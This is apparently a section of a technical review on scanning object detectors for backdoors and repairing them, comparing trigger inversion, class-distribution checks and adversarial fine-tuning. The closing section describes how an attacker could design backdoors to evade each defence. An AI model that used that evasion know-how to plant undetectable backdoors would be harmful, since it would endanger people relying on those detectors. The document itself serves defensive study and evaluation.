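One way to check a detector for a backdoor before using it is trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the detector and a few clean images. A scanner picks a source class and a target class, say "car" and "person", and stamps a trial patch on clean pictures of cars, much as an attacker would add a trigger.

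A mask sets the patch's shape and strength. The scanner runs the detector, measures how far the output is from "person", and works out which small change to each pixel of the patch would reduce that distance. It makes those changes and repeats the process. A penalty on the mask's size keeps the patch small. If a small patch makes the detector label nearly every car as a person, the detector probably has a backdoor.

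This works fairly well on image classifiers, but Shen, Cheng and colleagues found in *Django* (2023) that adapting it directly to detectors often failed. SSD, a one-stage detector, produces 8,732 candidate boxes per image. In one backdoored model, 84 of them lay around the attacked object, but the real trigger noticeably raised the target class's score in only about ten. The search averaged over all 84, so the boxes where the trigger had little effect largely determined how the patch changed.

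Django weights each box according to its overlap with the object and its current score for the target class. The weight follows a bell curve over the scores, initially centred at 0.1. As the search goes on, the curve moves and narrows to favour boxes that are close to changing class, while boxes that have already changed lose weight.

Testing all 6,320 ordered pairs of COCO classes for a backdoor would take too long, so Shen and colleagues shorten the list by running the detector on clean images. A backdoor often affects the detector's output even without the trigger. For example, a detector backdoored to label cars as persons ranks "person" unusually high for cars in clean images. This check reduced the COCO list to about 93 pairs on average. Across the datasets, the shortened lists included the true pair for more than 88% of the backdoored models.

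Shen and colleagues tested the scanner Django on 168 models from TrojAI, a competition in which the US research agency IARPA gives participants clean and backdoored models to tell apart. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Django scored between 0.875 and 1.0, depending on the detector and dataset, while earlier methods adapted from image classification averaged about 0.59. These results combine misclassification and disappearance attacks, so they don't show how well Django detects redirection alone.

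In 2024, *ODSCAN*, by Siyuan Cheng, Shen and colleagues, extended the search to all the attack types in TrojAI, including those that generate objects or shift boxes sideways. (Yize Cheng led the clean-label study.) ODSCAN first stamps random patches on or near objects and keeps the five pairs of classes that respond most strongly. It then optimizes a patch for 20 rounds against all the boxes near the object, and for 10 more with each box weighted by its score for the target class. The search also adjusts the patch's outline, because some TrojAI backdoors respond only to a precise shape.

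Patches can also fool detectors that have no backdoor, which can cause false alarms. On one clean TrojAI model, ODSCAN's search found a patch that made the model mistake one traffic sign for a similar one 60% of the time. ODSCAN therefore flags a model only if the reconstructed patch works on at least 60% of the images and produces the target class with a confidence of at least 0.8.

| TrojAI attack type | Backdoored models found |
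|---|---|
| Misclassification | 50 of 52 |
| Disappearance | 44 of 47 |
| Generation | 14 of 16 |
| Shifted box | 15 of 15 |

Across these tests, ODSCAN wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean models. In the competition, it came second in round 10 with an ROC-AUC of 0.951, behind the winner's 0.963. It won the more varied round 13 with 0.926, ahead of the next entry's 0.763.

The 50 of 52 result is strong evidence for the kind of redirection that TrojAI tests, in which one source class becomes one target class. TrojAI's backdoored models also had attack success rates above 90%. A backdoor that redirects only half of the intended objects might be harder to reconstruct and could still be dangerous.

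### Reading predictions before non-maximum suppression

DistScan, a method by Wang and colleagues (August 2026), counts how often each class appears among the detector's raw predictions on clean images, before non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes any. It does not look for a trigger. A normally trained detector should predict classes in roughly the proportions of its training data. A detector with a GMA backdoor targeting "person" was trained on many images in which every object was labelled a person, so it tends to predict persons too often even when no trigger is present.

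The method discards raw predictions that score below 0.0005 and calculates each class's share of the rest. It compares these shares with the class shares in the training data using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ more. It classifies a detector as backdoored if the divergence exceeds a set threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested 288 models. Each combination of dataset and detector had 18 clean models and 18 for each of three attacks. The next table shows the results for GMA, including those of ODSCAN and MIA (module inconsistency analysis). MIA, a method by Zhang, Liang and Li (2024), compares the two stages of a two-stage detector, so it cannot be used on YOLOv5. Each cell gives the number of backdoored models found, then the number of clean models wrongly flagged, both out of 18.

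| GMA models | DistScan | MIA | ODSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, VOC | 18 / 0 | – | 0 / 0 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 15 / 0 | 16 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 15 / 0 | – | 0 / 0 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 18 / 0 | 15 / 12 | 0 / 0 |

DistScan found 66 of the 72 GMA models and raised no false alarms. It did about as well on the two *Detector Collapse* attacks, with 94% to 100% accuracy on blinding and 92% to 100% on sponge.

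These figures are somewhat optimistic because Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on the same models they then scored. The method also depends on its settings, especially with Faster R-CNN. On COCO, raising the minimum score from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered its accuracy on GMA from 100% to 61%, when guessing would score 50%. With this detector, whole pictures also worked less well than cropped objects.

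There is less evidence on RMA. Wang and colleagues trained another 360 models on VOC, covering RMA, disappearance and generation attacks and adding two detectors, YOLOv8 and DETR. DistScan's mean ROC-AUC across these attack types combined was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for MIA and 0.58 for ODSCAN. RMA may be harder for DistScan to detect than GMA, because poisoning one object per image, as Dunnett and colleagues do, changes the class balance much less.

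### Can a scanner find a backdoor that attacks every class?

ODSCAN found none of the 72 GMA models in that test. Wang and colleagues say this is mainly because ODSCAN searches for one source class and one target class, while GMA has no particular source class. Dunnett and colleagues make the same objection to ODSCAN and Django, and apply it to BadDet and BadDet+, but they did not run either scanner.

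Yet Cheng and colleagues had already tested ODSCAN on GMA. It detected 29 of 30 backdoored models and wrongly flagged none of the 30 clean ones. They regard GMA as ordinary misclassification that affects more objects.

Cheng and colleagues have the stronger logical argument. A backdoor that turns every object into a person also turns cars into persons, so a search limited to that pair of classes can still succeed. The scanner needs only one working pair, and a backdoor that affects every class creates more of them.

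The experiments differ in several other ways that could explain the results. Cheng and colleagues used TrojAI's synthetic traffic-sign images with SSD, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. Wang and colleagues used ordinary photographs with YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and they varied the trigger's pattern, size and position as well as the poisoning rate. Position could matter because ODSCAN tries its patches on or near objects. Cheng and colleagues report that a trigger that works far from an object also works close to it, but this may not hold for every detector, because the GMA backdoor that Liu and colleagues planted in DETR worked almost only near the corner used in training.

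The two groups describe the scanner differently. Wang and colleagues write that ODSCAN can reconstruct only patches of one solid colour, so it fails on a chessboard pattern. Cheng and colleagues describe optimizing a full pattern and show a reconstructed traffic sign that closely resembles the original trigger. The retest may have used a version or configuration of ODSCAN that differs from the published description.

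ODSCAN also classified every clean model as clean and missed every blinding and sponge model. A search that never found a working patch, for any reason, would give the same result. To isolate the effect of a missing source class, Wang and colleagues would have needed to test models trained on the same photographs with the same kinds of trigger, but to misclassify only cars as persons. Their explanation would be convincing if ODSCAN found those models and missed the GMA models, but if it missed both, the cause would lie elsewhere.

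Neither group gives a separate result for RMA that can attack any class. Cheng and colleagues did not run ODSCAN on it because they considered it covered by TrojAI's misclassification attacks. Shen and colleagues report ROC-AUCs of 0.8 and 0.9 for Django on two further attacks, one from *BadDet* and one from work on combinations of objects as triggers, so an attack outside TrojAI does not automatically defeat this kind of search. Still, ODSCAN failed so completely in the retest that a buyer has good reason not to treat a clean result from it as proof that a detector has no backdoor.

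### Retraining on clean images

A buyer whose scanner finds a backdoor still has a detector that is unsafe to use. The simplest repair is to fine-tune it on clean images. Dunnett and colleagues tried this on FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO detectors backdoored with BadDet or BadDet+ redirection, or with BadDet+ disappearance. They used about 5% of the clean training data (500 images for VOC and 100 for the Mapillary traffic signs).

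The defence barely worked. On VOC, the median attack success rate (ASR) was still 94.5% with both kinds of attack pooled, and the median true detection rate (TDR) for redirection was 9.8%. On the traffic signs, ASR was 72.2% and TDR was 35.9%. Fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that are inactive on clean images, did even worse.

Redirection faded much more when Chan and colleagues fine-tuned COCO detectors on VOC than it did in the newer tests. The newer tests used clean images from the same dataset as the poisoned ones, so the classes matched and the final layer did not need replacing. This suggests that clean images alone do not undo redirection, and that the change of classes caused much of the fading in the earlier test. The amount of data may also matter, since the newer tests used 500 images, far fewer than the whole VOC training set.

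Adversarial fine-tuning trains the detector on harder examples. Because the defender does not know the trigger, the method searches for a substitute. In each training image, it picks one object and looks for a faint pattern within that object's box that makes the detector misbehave, changing no pixel by more than about 3% of its range. A backdoored detector has already learned a shortcut from the trigger to the wrong output, and the search will often find a pattern that uses the same shortcut. Training the detector to answer correctly despite the pattern should then weaken the backdoor too.

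Dunnett and colleagues compare two ways of searching for a trigger pattern. Classification-loss maximization looks for any pattern that makes the classification worse. Soft-branch minimization measures how close the object is to being redirected and to disappearing, and gives more weight to whichever is closer. The second method suits a defender who does not know which attack to expect.

The repair then adds two terms to the ordinary training loss. Write s_y for the score of the true class, s_o for the highest score of any other class and τ for the detection threshold:

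recovery = log(1 + e^(τ − s_y))

suppression = log(1 + e^(s_o − τ))

The recovery term falls as the score of the true class rises, and the suppression term falls as the highest score among the wrong classes drops. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the pattern makes the parked car score 0.12 for "car" and 0.81 for "person". Recovery is then 0.90 and suppression 0.86. If training changes the "car" score to 0.80 and the "person" score to 0.10, recovery falls to 0.55 and suppression to 0.51.

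Both terms apply only to predictions that the detector's matching procedure assigns to the chosen object. The ordinary detection loss adds up errors from the whole image, so errors from the background and other objects can outweigh those from the one object that needs repair.

The table shows median results for redirection alone. "Clean mAP kept" compares the repaired detector with the same detector before repair, when it already had the backdoor.

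| Repair | VOC: ASR | VOC: TDR | VOC: clean mAP kept | Signs: ASR | Signs: TDR | Signs: clean mAP kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-branch, without the two terms | 64.9% | 71.1% | 96.8% | 23.9% | 89.2% | 96.7% |
| Soft-branch, with the two terms | 12.6% | 67.6% | 89.7% | 1.4% | 86.1% | 89.4% |
| Loss maximization, random objects, with the two terms | 22.5% | 63.0% | 98.2% | 2.0% | 91.6% | 98.9% |

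The soft-branch rows use objects that the detector already finds confidently, which is the version Dunnett and colleagues recommend. Both rows describe detectors after repair, so the difference between them is the effect of the two terms.

The recommended soft-branch version lowers clean mAP by about a tenth, in addition to any loss from the backdoor itself. A detector that scored 56 with the backdoor would drop to about 50. On the traffic signs, loss maximization with randomly chosen objects removed almost as much redirection, restored more of the correct labels and lowered clean mAP by only 1%. Dunnett and colleagues prefer the soft-branch version because it is more reliable across both kinds of attack, but a defender worried only about redirected signs would do better with loss maximization on randomly chosen objects.

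The two terms did not help against disappearance attacks. With the soft-branch search, the attack success rate (ASR) rose slightly on VOC, from 36.4% to 37.9%, and rose from 13.8% to 25.1% on the traffic signs. This difference does not show in pooled results.

### Why a lower success rate does not restore the label

On VOC, adding the two terms cut ASR by 52 points but also lowered TDR by 3.5 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing the false label, without adding correct ones. Some objects had probably carried both labels before and kept only the right one, while others ended up with neither.

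If training lowers "person" to 0.10 and leaves "car" at 0.12, the attack no longer counts towards ASR, but the detector does not report the car either. All three detectors in these tests score each class independently, so lowering one score does not raise another. The recovery term should raise the score for the correct class, but it trains on substitute patterns, and what the detector learns from them may not fully transfer to the real trigger.

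A detector with the median VOC figures would give the target label to 12.6% of triggered objects and the original label to 67.6%. At least 19.8% would get neither label, because the detector would either miss them or report them as something else. The medians combine different detectors, attacks and samples of clean data, so this breakdown is only a rough guide.

Fine-pruning is a more extreme example. Removing more than 50% to 70% of the prunable parts, depending on the detector, brought ASR below 50%. But TDR did not improve and clean mAP collapsed, so the attack failed because the detector had largely stopped working.

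The repaired traffic-sign detectors had about the same median TDR on real signs with a blue note as on edited images, though their results varied more on the real signs. Repair was harder on COCO. With 1,000 clean images, the median ASR stayed below 33% for FCOS and DINO, but Dunnett and colleagues found that weaker detectors make it difficult to find patterns that expose the backdoor rather than ordinary mistakes. They did not test Faster R-CNN, so it is unclear how well the repair works on a detector with a softmax.

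### What each defence needs and how an attacker could respond

| Defence | Access to the detector | Clean data | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODPure | Final boxes and scores | None | About 15 seconds per image on an RTX 3090 |
| Django | Full, including weights | 10 images per class | 4 to 35 minutes per model |
| ODSCAN | Full, including weights | About 20 images per class | 3 to 13 minutes per model |
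| DistScan | Raw predictions before NMS | About 10 objects per class, plus the training data's class counts | One pass over a few hundred images |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Full, including weights | 100 to 1,000 labelled images | 2 to 5 seconds per batch of 8 on an H100 |

ODPure takes 15 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a moving vehicle, though it could clean a dataset or check recordings afterwards. Detector Cleanse and TRACE also run on every incoming image, but they need far less computing than a diffusion model. Adversarial fine-tuning happens only once, and at the speeds in the table, 30 passes over 500 images would take between one and just over two and a half hours. It still works with only 125 VOC images, but less well, with a pooled median ASR of 26.9% compared with 16.3% for 500.

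An attacker who knows which defence to expect can design the backdoor around it. *ODPure* tests this with triggers that might survive its repairs, and a plain white square survived best. With this trigger, the attack success rate for misclassification was still 53% to 73% after the repair. The main text says the method cuts this attack's success by more than 60%, but the supplement shows reductions of only 22% to 35% for misclassification.

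The white square also often left objects with both their true label and the target label. For Faster R-CNN on VOC, ASR after the repair was 72.6%, yet mAP against the true labels was 74.6. If the average recall across classes also holds for all attacked objects together, at least 45% of them had both labels. The voting step groups boxes separately for each class and needs only about ten agreeing detections from the 45 copies, so "car" and "person" can both pass for the same object.

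Shen and colleagues tried to evade Django by training a backdoor to give the target class a low score. Django found the backdoor when the attacker aimed for a score of 0.8 or 0.6, but missed it at 0.51. The 0.51 attack still succeeded every time at a threshold of 0.1, and 57% of the time at 0.6. But the attacker had to train the original class towards a score of 0.49, so at a low threshold the detector would probably report both classes.

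Cheng and colleagues report that ODSCAN resisted a similar low-confidence attack and backdoors with several effects at once. It also reconstructed triggers with complicated shapes, but in that test they gave it the correct target class, so it did not have to choose among pairs.

Dunnett and colleagues varied the trigger's appearance but did not test an attacker who trains a backdoor to survive adversarial fine-tuning. The main experiments on DistScan do not include an informed attacker either. DistScan's weak point may be the class counts it uses for comparison. A buyer often has to get these from the detector's supplier, and a dishonest supplier could include the false labels in the counts, making an excess of "person" predictions look normal.
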